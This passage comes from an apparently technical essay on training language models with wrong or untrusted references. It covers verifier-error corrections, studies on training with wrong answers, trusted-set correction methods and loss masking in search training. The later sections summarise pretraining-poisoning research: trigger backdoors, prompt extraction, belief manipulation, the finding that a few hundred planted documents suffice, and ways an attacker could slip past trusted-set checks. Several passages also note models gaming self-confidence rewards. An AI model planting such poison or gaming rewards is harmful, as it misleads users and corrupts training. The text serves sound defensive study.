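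The *forward correction* needs only $b$. It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by $b$ and for each rejected answer by $b-1$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the values are:

| | If accepted | If rejected | Average for a right answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.286 | −0.143 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

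For a right answer, the backward correction averages $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$. On average, the forward correction has no direct effect on right answers and makes wrong ones less likely. Since probabilities must sum to one, right answers then become more likely, as in clean training, but the effect is 0.7 times as strong.

The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so ordinary GRPO would cancel it when normalizing rewards within each group. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the usual advantages.

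They tested the forward correction on a rule-based mathematics verifier and estimated $b$ by having a small language model recheck some rejected answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 25.2 over six benchmarks before training, 41.1 after training with the uncorrected verifier, and 43.1 with the correction. It averaged 39.3 when they simply restored points to the answers that the small model accepted.

### When the stored answer is wrong every time

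The threshold and the corrections work differently when errors are fixed to a question. If the stored answer is wrong, no right answer can pass, so $b = 1$ for that question. If $f$ is the share of the model's wrong answers that match the stored one, then $a = f$ and $J = -f$. In the supplier group, five of the six wrong rollouts match "Orison Fabrication", so $J$ is about −0.83 when that is the stored answer. $J$ would be 0 if the stored answer were a supplier that no rollout names.

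Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish *active* from *inactive* wrong labels in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* An active label is one the model sometimes produces, so training can reinforce it. An inactive label gives every rollout a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

The effect of a 30% error rate therefore depends on how the errors are spread across questions. If each group has a 30% chance of inversion, $J$ is 0.4 on every question, and the model can learn from all of them. If 30% of the stored answers are wrong, $J$ is 1 on most questions and zero or negative on the rest. A correction that uses a single pair of error rates can't repair the rest, because $a+b$ is at least 1 on each of those questions.

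The model may still get some of them right, since questions share skills. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half the labels wrong and compared its most common answers with the true ones. At first, accuracy rose about equally on correctly and incorrectly labelled questions, and only later did the incorrectly labelled ones fall behind. Their explanation is that an update on one question also changes the probability of correct answers elsewhere. They derive a limit on the share of wrong labels for which this works:

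$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the typical sizes of the advantages on correctly and incorrectly labelled questions, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning on one question carries over to another. If the advantages are equally large and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit is one third. The derivation assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. The supplier group doesn't meet this condition, because "Orison Fabrication" outnumbers "Brindle Components" by five to two.

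### The dispute over training on wrong answers

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that models improved even when every stored answer was wrong. According to Zhu and Kang, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by up to 24% and came within 5% of the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggested that the models had learned useful ways of reasoning before this training, and that almost any reward could bring out that reasoning.

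Zhu and Kang examined the training set, which consisted of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a verifier had marked wrong. They found that eight of a sample of 20 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the set stored only one, and in other cases the verifier had failed to match equivalent expressions. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every correct answer to each problem, and used a symbolic checker and another model to find matches. This removed 16.4% of the "wrong" answers and left 12,769 problems. The exact share of right answers is uncertain, because an answer that matched one of GPT-5 Pro's mistakes would also have been removed.

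They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers and compared it with the same model trained on correct ones. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on problems from AIME and 8.5% lower on problems from AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The drop grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. When half the answers were wrong, five variants of the algorithm, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and Cai and colleagues' forward correction, did no better overall than plain GRPO. The forward correction failed even when given the true error rate, as one would expect when each question's error stays the same throughout training.

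The wrong answers were active, since a Qwen model had written them. The model earned rewards 149% higher on them than on correct answers, because it was relearning its own mistakes. It still did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but worse with several. Its scores were no better than those of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so some of the improvement Shao and colleagues saw probably came from better formatting.

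The right answers hidden in the original set may explain another part of the difference, but probably not all of it. If the loss grows steadily with the share of wrong answers, removing the right ones, about 16% of the set, should increase the loss by about 1.5 percentage points. The reported loss rose by more than that, from under 5% to 9%. Zhu and Kang used most of Shao and colleagues' settings, but small differences in training could matter at this scale.

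Their other experiment used errors that people had made. Each of the 600 database questions asks the model to write a query in SQL, a language for searching databases, and the reward depends on whether that query returns the same results as the stored one. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Five models with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters trained on both the original and corrected versions, and all five scored lower with the original answers, by 5.7% to 12.1%. This result is harder to dismiss than the mathematics one because the errors are real and the models come from several developers. It also shows that the models can tolerate some errors, since scores fell by at most 12.1% even though 62% of the original items needed correcting.

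### How the starting model changes the result

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen models with Meta's Llama models while corrupting up to 90% of the labels. Qwen models kept learning from mathematics and science questions even when many labels were wrong. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama models did clearly worse on mathematics, and Qwen models did clearly worse on graph puzzles. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training, in which the Qwen models had seen a great deal of mathematics, including an extra trillion tokens of it for the specialized versions, but few graph puzzles.

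Llama's training reward looked much the same regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that Llama was memorizing the labels. In a related experiment, models were trained on only eight problems. Llama came close to the maximum reward after 55 steps. A mathematics-trained Qwen model took 302 steps, but its scores on other problems improved far more. The models that memorized often gave reasoning that didn't support their answers.

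Rahman and colleagues also gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more mathematics text, then trained it to imitate solutions with the reasoning written out. The model could then learn despite wrong labels, which it had failed to do before. This is better evidence than the comparison between model families, which differ in many other ways. It also fits Yang and colleagues' limit, if a model with more relevant background carries more over from one question to the next.

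### References that the model supplies itself

Some trainers don't use stored answers. With *majority voting*, the most common answer in the group becomes the reference. With *self-confidence* rewards, the model scores higher the more certain it is of what it wrote. Rahman and colleagues found that such rewards worked for Qwen on mathematics and science but not for Llama, or for Qwen on graph puzzles. They also cite earlier work in which long training on such rewards ended in collapse, as the models learned to raise the reward without becoming more accurate.

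Majority voting and confidence rewards both keep reinforcing an answer after the model has settled on it, even if it is wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every rollout, majority voting counts them all as correct. A confidence reward keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in that answer. Both methods depend on the model being right more often than it makes any particular mistake, and a persuasive false page removes that advantage. In the supplier group, majority voting would make "Orison Fabrication" the reference and give the two correct rollouts −1.29 each, the same value they would get from a wrong stored answer.

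Yang and colleagues use majority voting more cautiously, to replace some stored answers. After an initial period, their method overwrites a label if the majority answer has been gaining votes and is also the one that has led most often so far. They trained on 800 mathematics problems and tested on six benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 24.8. With labels that the model was unlikely ever to produce, the averages were:

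| Share of labels that were wrong | Plain GRPO | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 |

With active wrong labels, the average gain across all error rates was 3.9 points. These are strong results for mathematics, where mistakes tend to differ from one another while correct solutions agree. They may not carry over to search, where a false page can lead most rollouts to the same wrong name. If training makes the model trust such pages more, that name will steadily gain votes, and the method would then replace a correct "Brindle Components" with "Orison Fabrication".

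### How much of the disagreement remains

Much of the disagreement disappears once the kinds of error are separated:

| Study | Errors | Model and task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups inverted, redrawn each time | Qwen3 8B, Python | About 2 points |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of answers wrong, fixed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 1.5% |
| Zhu and Kang | All answers wrong, fixed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 9.8% |
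| Zhu and Kang | 62% of items with human errors, fixed | Five models, SQL | 5.7% to 12.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50% of labels wrong and out of reach, fixed | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 8.4 points, compared with 10% wrong |

Plesner and colleagues' results are consistent with Zhu and Kang's, because a model can average out errors that change from one encounter to the next but not a wrong answer that stays the same. Plesner and colleagues say that their inversions don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang make a similar point about an earlier study in which models coped with 40% of rewards flipped at random. They note that most verifiers in use follow fixed rules, so random flips don't represent their errors.

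The starting model explains some of the remaining differences in results. A Qwen model with a strong background in mathematics may improve under almost any reward, so an experiment that uses only such models is weak evidence about the reward. But a strong starting model does not reliably protect against errors in the reference. The models in the SQL experiment were much larger and still lost accuracy.

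Other results fit neither explanation. Labels that the model can't produce should only waste attempts, yet Yang and colleagues found that scores fell by 8.4 points when the share of such labels rose from 10% to 50%. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen models learned about as much from eight mathematics problems as from 2,048. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers as answers, which a model should rarely match, and accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. Lucky guesses may be responsible, because GRPO gives a rollout an advantage of +3.87 when it is the only one in a group of 16 to match.

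A result from Cai and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the threshold theory. They made their verifier's false-negative rate depend on the format of the answer, at 5% for some formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. $J$ was positive in both cases, so under that theory the model should have improved. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6, while with the forward correction it rose to 31.9. The verifier also gave the same verdict whenever the same answer came up, so its errors couldn't average out over repeats. It is not clear why this should leave the model worse than before training.

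For a model that reads untrusted pages, which references are wrong matters more than what share of them are. A few scattered mistakes in a large set would probably do little harm, since one wrong answer in ten caused only a 1.5% loss. The same number of mistakes would do more harm if the trainers had copied them from the kind of page the model is supposed to distrust, because those wrong answers would all be active and each would reward the same habit of trusting such pages. When trainers can recheck only part of a set, they should start with the questions whose stored answers match a claim on a page they have reason to doubt.

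## Using a small trusted set to correct a large untrusted one

Rechecking an answer corrects that answer, but it can also reveal a pattern of errors, such as a labeller who confuses two categories or a website that is usually wrong. Trainers can use the pattern to correct thousands of unchecked items. Researchers developed the main methods for this before 2020, mostly on image classifiers far smaller than today's language models. The methods depend on the checked examples revealing what is wrong with the rest, which an attacker will try to prevent.

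### When most of the data is false

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a dataset in which only a fraction $\alpha$ of the points come from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including points an adversary chose after seeing the good ones.

Suppose 1,000 online reports state how many days Brindle Components takes to deliver. Honest customers wrote 300 of them, which centre on 10 days. Two competitors planted 350 each, one set centred on 20 days and the other on 40. Within each group, the reports have a standard deviation of one day. The average of all the reports is

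$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.35 \times 20 + 0.35 \times 40 = 24$$

which matches none of the groups. The median is close to 20, the first competitor's figure, and the honest group is the smallest of the three. Nothing in the numbers marks it as honest, so no method can pick it out from the reports alone.

The reports do narrow the answer to 10, 20 or 40. The goal of *list-decodable learning* is a short list of answers like this, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. For an average, the list needs at most a constant times $1/\alpha$ entries. This is roughly because any group that might be the honest one must contain at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and only three separate groups of 300 fit into 1,000 reports. False points near the honest ones can shift their average only a little, while those far away form a separate group. If the points have a standard deviation of at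 most $\sigma$ in every direction, the best entry is within a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/\alpha}$ of the true average. When at least 51% of the data is good, one entry is enough.

To choose from the list, the learner needs outside information. In what Charikar and colleagues call the *semi-verified* model, this information is a few points that are guaranteed to come from the right source. Here, a single call to a real customer who waited 11 days would be enough to choose. The number of checks needed to choose among $m$ candidates grows only as $\log m$, because the chance that a given wrong candidate fits the checked points best shrinks exponentially with the number of checks.

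A liar can make the choice harder by staying close to the truth. If the reports in each group follow a bell curve and a competitor centres its reports on 12 days, one check will be closer to the false group about 16% of the time, and the average of four checks about 2% of the time. If the false reports centre on 10.2 days, even the average of 100 checks will be closer to the false group 16% of the time, but the resulting error is only a fifth of a day. Language models don't have this limit on the harm, since a website can match honest ones on almost everything and still contain false information about a single supplier.

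The theory is also more limited than the example suggests. It assumes a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex. Even for linear classification, where the loss is convex, Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their general bound is essentially vacuous.

### Estimating how labels go wrong

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduces *gold loss correction*, which uses trusted examples to measure the errors in untrusted ones. The method is for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes.

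1. Train a first classifier on the untrusted set, errors included. It learns to predict the label an example would get, whether or not that label is right.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted examples. For each true class, average the probabilities it gives to each label. The averages form one row of a table of error rates.
3. Train a second classifier. On untrusted examples, convert its output with the table before comparing it with the stored label. On trusted examples, compare the output with the label directly.

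Suppose the task is to sort claims into true and false, and the second step produces this table:

| | Labelled "true" | Labelled "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Claim is false | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the second classifier gives a claim a probability $s$ of being true, the table implies that its label will be "true" with probability

$$0.9s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.6s$$

If labellers mark a type of false claim as true 30% of the time, an uncorrected classifier fits their labels best by giving such claims a 30% chance of being true. With the correction, the best fit is the right answer, $s = 0$. The factor of 0.6 is Youden's index again, $1 - 0.3 - 0.1$. It plays the same role as in the reward corrections that rely on known error rates, except that here the rates come from the trusted set.

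The correction can even make use of labels that are always reversed. The table would then show that every "true" means "false", and the classifier could learn as much as from correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this kind of systematic error, which they call a flip, along with uniform corruption, in which a random class replaces the true one. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the untrusted labels in steps of ten points. The table below gives the area under the resulting error curve, which is roughly the average error in percent, when 5% of the data was trusted:

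| Data | Corruption | Trusted data only | No correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Uniform | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Flip | 39.6 | 53.3 | 6.6 |
| IMDB, film reviews | Uniform | 36.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| IMDB, film reviews | Flip | 36.9 | 49.2 | 25.2 |

Correction helped most with flips, where the errors follow a simple rule. It helped less when the wrong labels came from a weak image classifier that was right 40% of the time. With 1% of the data trusted, it reduced the error only from 28.3% to 26.9%, and with 10%, from 25.9% to 19.2%. The classifier results are probably a better indication of how well correction would work on labels written by a language model, whose mistakes also vary from one item to the next.

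### Reweighting examples and sources

The table of error rates treats all examples of a class alike. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, instead decide separately how much the model should learn from each example. Their rule favours an example if learning from it would also reduce the loss on the trusted set. At each training step:

1. Draw a batch of untrusted examples and a batch of trusted ones.
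2. For each untrusted example $i$, compute the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase the loss on that example. Training moves them the opposite way. Let $g_v$ be the average gradient of the trusted batch.
3. Ask how the trusted loss $L_v$ would change if example $i$ had a small weight $\epsilon_i$. With a step size of $\eta$, the answer at zero weight is

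$$\frac{\partial L_v}{\partial \epsilon_i} = -\eta\, g_v \cdot g_i$$

4. Give the example a weight proportional to $g_v \cdot g_i$, or zero if that is negative. Scale the weights to sum to one, then take the actual training step.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the trusted gradient is $(2, 1)$, and three untrusted examples have gradients $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Their dot products with the trusted gradient are 3, 1 and −2. Setting the negative product to zero and dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third example gets no weight in this step because it would have made the model worse on the trusted set. The extra calculations make training take about three times as long.

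Ren and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels corrupted. In one test the wrong labels were spread over all the classes, and 1,000 images were trusted. In the other, they all named a single "background" class, and only 100 images were trusted. The accuracies were:

| Method | Spread over all classes | One background class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Random weights, no trusted set | 86.1% | 69.5% |
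| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on trusted images | 78.7% | 85.2% (with early stopping) |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 86.7% |

Reweighting performed best in both tests, but most of its lead over no correction has other explanations. Random weights did almost as well when the errors were spread across classes, probably because they keep the network from memorizing wrong labels. When the wrong labels all named the same class, the trusted images mattered far more, but fine-tuning on them was almost as effective. Reweighting needed very little trusted data. In a similar test, using only 15 trusted images lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain.

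Hendrycks and colleagues also ran this reweighting method on their own tests. On CIFAR-10 its error averaged 27.3, compared with 6.9 for gold loss correction. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 70.0, worse than the 54.4 for no correction. Researchers may not tune a rival method as well as their own, but a gap this large suggests that reweighting is sensitive to its settings or to the kind of label error.

For text from the web, it may be more natural to weight whole sources. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with a small reference set. They define the *discrepancy* $d_i$ as the largest difference in error rate that any classifier of the chosen type would show between source $i$ and the reference set. If some classifier does well on one and badly on the other, the source differs in a way that matters to the task. The weights $\alpha_i$,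 which sum to one, then minimize

$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose two sources have 100 reviews each and discrepancies of 0.1 and 0.5. With $\lambda = 10$, the first gets 65% of the weight. With $\lambda = 5$ it gets 84%, and with $\lambda = 2$ it gets everything. Konstantinov and Lampert choose $\lambda$ by testing different values on the reference set.

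Konstantinov and Lampert applied this to Amazon reviews of 957 products, using simple linear classifiers that judged whether a review was positive. For each product, 100 of its own reviews served as the reference set, and every other product was a source. Weighting the sources gave an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the reference set alone and 31.2% for training on everything equally. The gain was modest, but the sources were only of mixed relevance. In a second experiment, with animal photographs, they deliberately damaged the data from some of 59 sources in six ways. With 50 sources damaged, weighting clearly beat training on the reference set alone in 442 of 510 comparisons and was never clearly worse. With all 59 damaged, it did no better than the reference set alone, as expected, because the sources had nothing left to teach.

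### Applying the idea to language models

Majority voting alone is unreliable for questions without stored answers, as the supplier group showed. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of questions with known answers to decide which majority answers the model should learn from.

1. For a short warm-up period, train only on the questions with known answers.
2. After each pass through the data, record the share of rollouts that match the known answer or, where there is none, the majority answer. Over time, each question builds up a sequence of these shares.
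3. Compare each unlabelled question's sequence with the average sequence for the labelled questions, using cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two sequences and ignores their overall size.
4. Train on the unlabelled questions whose sequences are most similar, along with the labelled ones.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way and averaged its scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

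| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| 45,000 without answers, best method | 38.3 |
| 1,000 with answers | 39.4 |
| 1,000 with answers and 3,000 without, simply combined, best method | 40.0 |
| The same 4,000, selected by *TraPO* | 42.6 |
| 4,000 with answers | 43.1 |
| 4,000 with answers and 12,000 without, selected by *TraPO* | 45.6 |
| 45,000 with answers | 45.5 |

Adding the unlabelled questions without selecting among them helped little, so most of the improvement came from the selection. The paper claims that the model trained with 4,000 answers beat the fully labelled model on every benchmark, but in its results the fully labelled model scored higher on AIME 2024 and AMC. With a Llama model, training without any answers collapsed within tens of steps, while *TraPO* kept improving.

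Like replacing labels by majority vote, this selection can fail when more rollouts take their answer from a false page as training goes on. Suppose the average for the labelled questions rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. If two of eight rollouts take their answer from the Orison review at first, then four, then six, its sequence is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75. The cosine similarity between the two sequences is exactly 1, so the method would treat "Orison Fabrication" as one of its most reliable answers.

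Other work weights the training text itself. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the general aim of finding weights for the training sources that minimize the trained model's loss on a validation set. Searching for these weights with a large model takes a lot of compute, so *BLISS* (2025) uses a 134-million-parameter model to find weights for the data of a 300-million-parameter one. The larger model then reached a lower test loss than with randomly selected data. But the validation set was a tenth of the same training data, which nobody had checked separately. Such a set can only show which text is typical of the collection, so it can't be used to detect falsehoods that are common there.

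A small checked set can also correct a judge's results. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have people grade some of the same answers as the judge to estimate its false-positive and false-negative rates. The formula used in the backward correction then converts the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts into an estimate of the model's accuracy. With the false-positive rate of 0.3 and false-negative rate of 0.1 from the table of claims, if the judge accepts 60% of the answers, the model's estimated accuracy is $(0.6 - 0.3)/0.6$, or 50%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, this correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models tested closer to those based on human votes.

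The corrected figure can be less precise than one based on human grades alone. With 200 human grades, half on right answers and half on wrong ones, the 95% interval for a true accuracy of 50% would be about 18 points wide, however many answers the judge graded. If people instead graded 200 of the model's answers directly, the interval would be about 14 points wide. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, that accuracy must exceed about 85% before calibrating the judge can be the better use of a large number of human grades. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

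This comparison leaves out an advantage of calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that trainers can reuse the error rates for every new model they test, if those rates stay the same. PPI++, an alternative method, needs separate human grades for each model.

### When the trusted set misses the problem

Reusing old error rates is risky during training because the policy changes. Suppose the policy learns to write more persuasive wrong answers, so that the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 30%, while still accepting 90% of right answers. If half the answers are right, the judge accepts 75% of all answers. Correcting with the old rates gives $(0.75 - 0.3)/0.6$, which is still 75%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains unbiased when the share of right answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers stay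 the same. Trainers who rely on a calibrated judge therefore need fresh human grades of the current policy's answers.

A trusted set can also misrepresent the data without any attacker. When all the labels were correct, Ren and colleagues' method did slightly worse than ordinary training, which they attribute to chance imbalances in the small trusted set. A larger bias would do more harm. If every trusted example came from an encyclopedia, accurate forum posts might get little weight because they are written differently. Similarly, Konstantinov and Lampert's discrepancy measures only how much a source differs from the trusted data, so it can be high for a dishonest source or for an honest one on another subject. In one of their experiments, reviews of USB drives were among the less useful sources for classifying book reviews, though nobody had tampered with them.

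Calibrated judges have this problem too. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate judges for different groups of cases, but warns that it may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. The best evidence that a narrow trusted set can still help comes from Yang and colleagues, who combined 1,000 mathematics questions with known answers and 1,000 unlabelled questions on other subjects. On three tests outside mathematics, the model averaged 56.9, compared with 57.8 when all 2,000 questions had answers. However, those questions had no misleading pages attached.

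An attacker can exploit the same gaps on purpose by behaving well wherever the trainers are likely to look. Each method in this section has a version of this weakness:

- In the table of claims, suppose 1% of the false claims concern Orison Fabrication and the attacker gets all of them labelled "true". The measured error rate for false claims rises only from 0.30 to 0.307. The corrected classifier then fits the Orison labels best by calling those claims certainly true.
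- Reweighting gives each example a single weight. A document with ten useful paragraphs and one planted claim can still lower the trusted loss, so the model learns the claim along with the rest.
- If 2% of a source's reviews are planted and the others resemble the reference set, no classifier's expected error rate can differ between the two by more than 2 points. With 100 reviews, chance alone moves an error rate of 30% by about 4.6 points.

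*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) argues that data selection doesn't remove the threat of poisoning. Random checks need a large sample to catch rare attacks. If one item in a thousand is poisoned, a random check of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of finding none, and one or two finds would hardly establish a pattern. Trainers will usually learn more by choosing what to check. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) does this for questions without stored answers, using a limited budget on those whose true answers should help training most. To guard against attackers, trainers would also have to prioritise questions where someone stands to gain from a wrong answer, even when the model and its sources all agree.

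## Keeping untrusted text from becoming the training target

Premise 2 requires a model to read untrusted text without learning to imitate it. This is fairly easy to arrange in reinforcement learning but much harder in *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns language and facts from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web.

### Reading text and learning to predict it

A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. As *context*, a token helps the model predict what comes later. As a *target*, it is the token that the model should have predicted, and the training loss for it is

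$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the Orison review is a target, and the model gives the word "Orison" a probability of 1% at the point where it appears. The loss is 4.6. At a probability of 10% it would be 2.3, so training raises the probability. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the review is true. If the review is only context, the loss has no term for "Orison", and the review affects training only by changing how well the model predicts later tokens.

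### The loss mask in search training

Jin and colleagues give each token $y_t$ in a search rollout a number $I(y_t)$, which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from a retrieved page. In simplified form, training on a rollout raises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t)\, A_t \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives the token. The zeros remove retrieved tokens from the sum, although the model can still read them. Jin and colleagues also leave these tokens out of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

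One of their example questions asks where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. A first search tells the model that the singer is Britney Spears, and the model then searches for her birthplace. The mask treats some of the words that follow like this:

| Word | Written by | $I$ | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "birthplace", in the query | Model | 1 | Target |
| "born", in the retrieved page | Search engine | 0 | Context only |
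| "McComb", in the retrieved page | Search engine | 0 | Context only |
| "Mississippi", in the retrieved page | Search engine | 0 | Context only |
| "McComb", in the answer | Model | 1 | Target |
| "Mississippi", in the answer | Model | 1 | Target |

Training teaches the model to answer "McComb, Mississippi" after reading the article about Spears, but not to recite the article.

Without the mask, the advantage would also apply to the retrieved tokens, where it works differently. Take a token with probability $p$. An update with advantage $A$ raises the model's score for that token in proportion to $(1-p)A$ when the token appears, and lowers it in proportion to $pA$ when another token appears instead. If the model chooses the token itself, it appears with probability $p$, and the average push is

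$$p(1-p)A - (1-p)pA = 0$$

When the model samples a token, a reward that doesn't depend on which token it chose has no effect on average. But a retrieved token appears regardless of the probability $p$ the model gave it, so the push on its logit is $(1-p)A$ every time, where $A$ is the advantage. When $A$ is positive, this trains the model to imitate the retrieved text, as in pretraining.

Suppose all eight rollouts in the supplier group retrieved the Orison review, but only the two correct ones went on to retrieve the records. The advantages for the review's text sum to zero, so the updates from it mostly cancel. The text of the records gets an advantage of +1.73 in both correct rollouts, so the model learns to recite records that it could have looked up. Training can reinforce false pages in the same way. Careful rollouts often read more pages, so some false pages will appear mainly in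 rollouts that succeed, and if retrieved text isn't masked, the model would learn to write pages it had correctly rejected.

Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen models with and without the mask and tested them on seven sets of questions. The 7-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer exactly 43.1% of the time on average with the mask and 34.3% without it, and it did better with the mask on every set. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it, but the unmasked version did slightly better on two sets. All the pages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the comparison shows that the mask helps a model learn to search but doesn't measure how much hostile text an unmasked model would absorb.

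Other methods for training models to search, including *R1-Searcher* (2025), use the same mask. *MaskSearch* (2025) also uses it in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate worked examples. The mask probably matters more there, because supervised fine-tuning makes every target more likely, with no negative advantages to offset this.

A loss mask depends on who wrote a token, so it doesn't exclude untrusted content that the model copies into its own output. *R-Search* (2025) has the model write down the evidence it finds, and trains on that evidence because the model produced it. This should help the model learn to select and combine facts. But if the model copies the Orison claim into its evidence and still ends with the right answer, the copied claim gets a positive advantage along with everything else the model wrote. Only the reward can discourage the model from repeating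 false claims in the text it writes.

### Poison that survives fine-tuning

Masking all untrusted text in pretraining would leave a model with almost nothing to learn from. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with a small part of that text. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, first to imitate good responses and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

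Three of their four attacks were *backdoors*, which change a model's behaviour only when a particular string of characters, the *trigger*, appears in its input.

| Attacker's aim | Trigger needed | Effect after fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write gibberish (denial of service) | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts |
| Make it repeat its private instructions (context extraction) | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
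| Make it comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking) | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Make it prefer a product or a false fact (belief manipulation) | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The jailbreak's failure can't be attributed to clean training. Even before fine-tuning, the models could not reliably produce coherent answers to harmful requests, so they had never learned the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates for the denial-of-service attack, which still worked when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or one million out of 100 billion. Without the trigger, the models poisoned at 0.1% wrote as coherently as clean ones, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack.

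Belief manipulation is closest to the supplier example, since it needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues planted conversations that favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. They then used questions kept out of training to check which answer the model assigned a higher probability. These probabilities can shift without changing the answer a user sees.

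### Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters

If attackers had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, large models would be hard to poison because their training sets are so large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, each pairing a trigger with gibberish.

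The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. The attack's use of a trigger may also help explain the result. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so no amount of it shows the model the trigger followed by normal text.

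This explanation would not apply to a false claim about a well-known subject, because honest pages contradict it. Results from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, nevertheless suggest that the amount of poison matters more than its share for some beliefs too. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroen over Renault, and measured how often the model considered the attacker's version more likely. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so its size and poisoning rate give the approximate amount of planted text:

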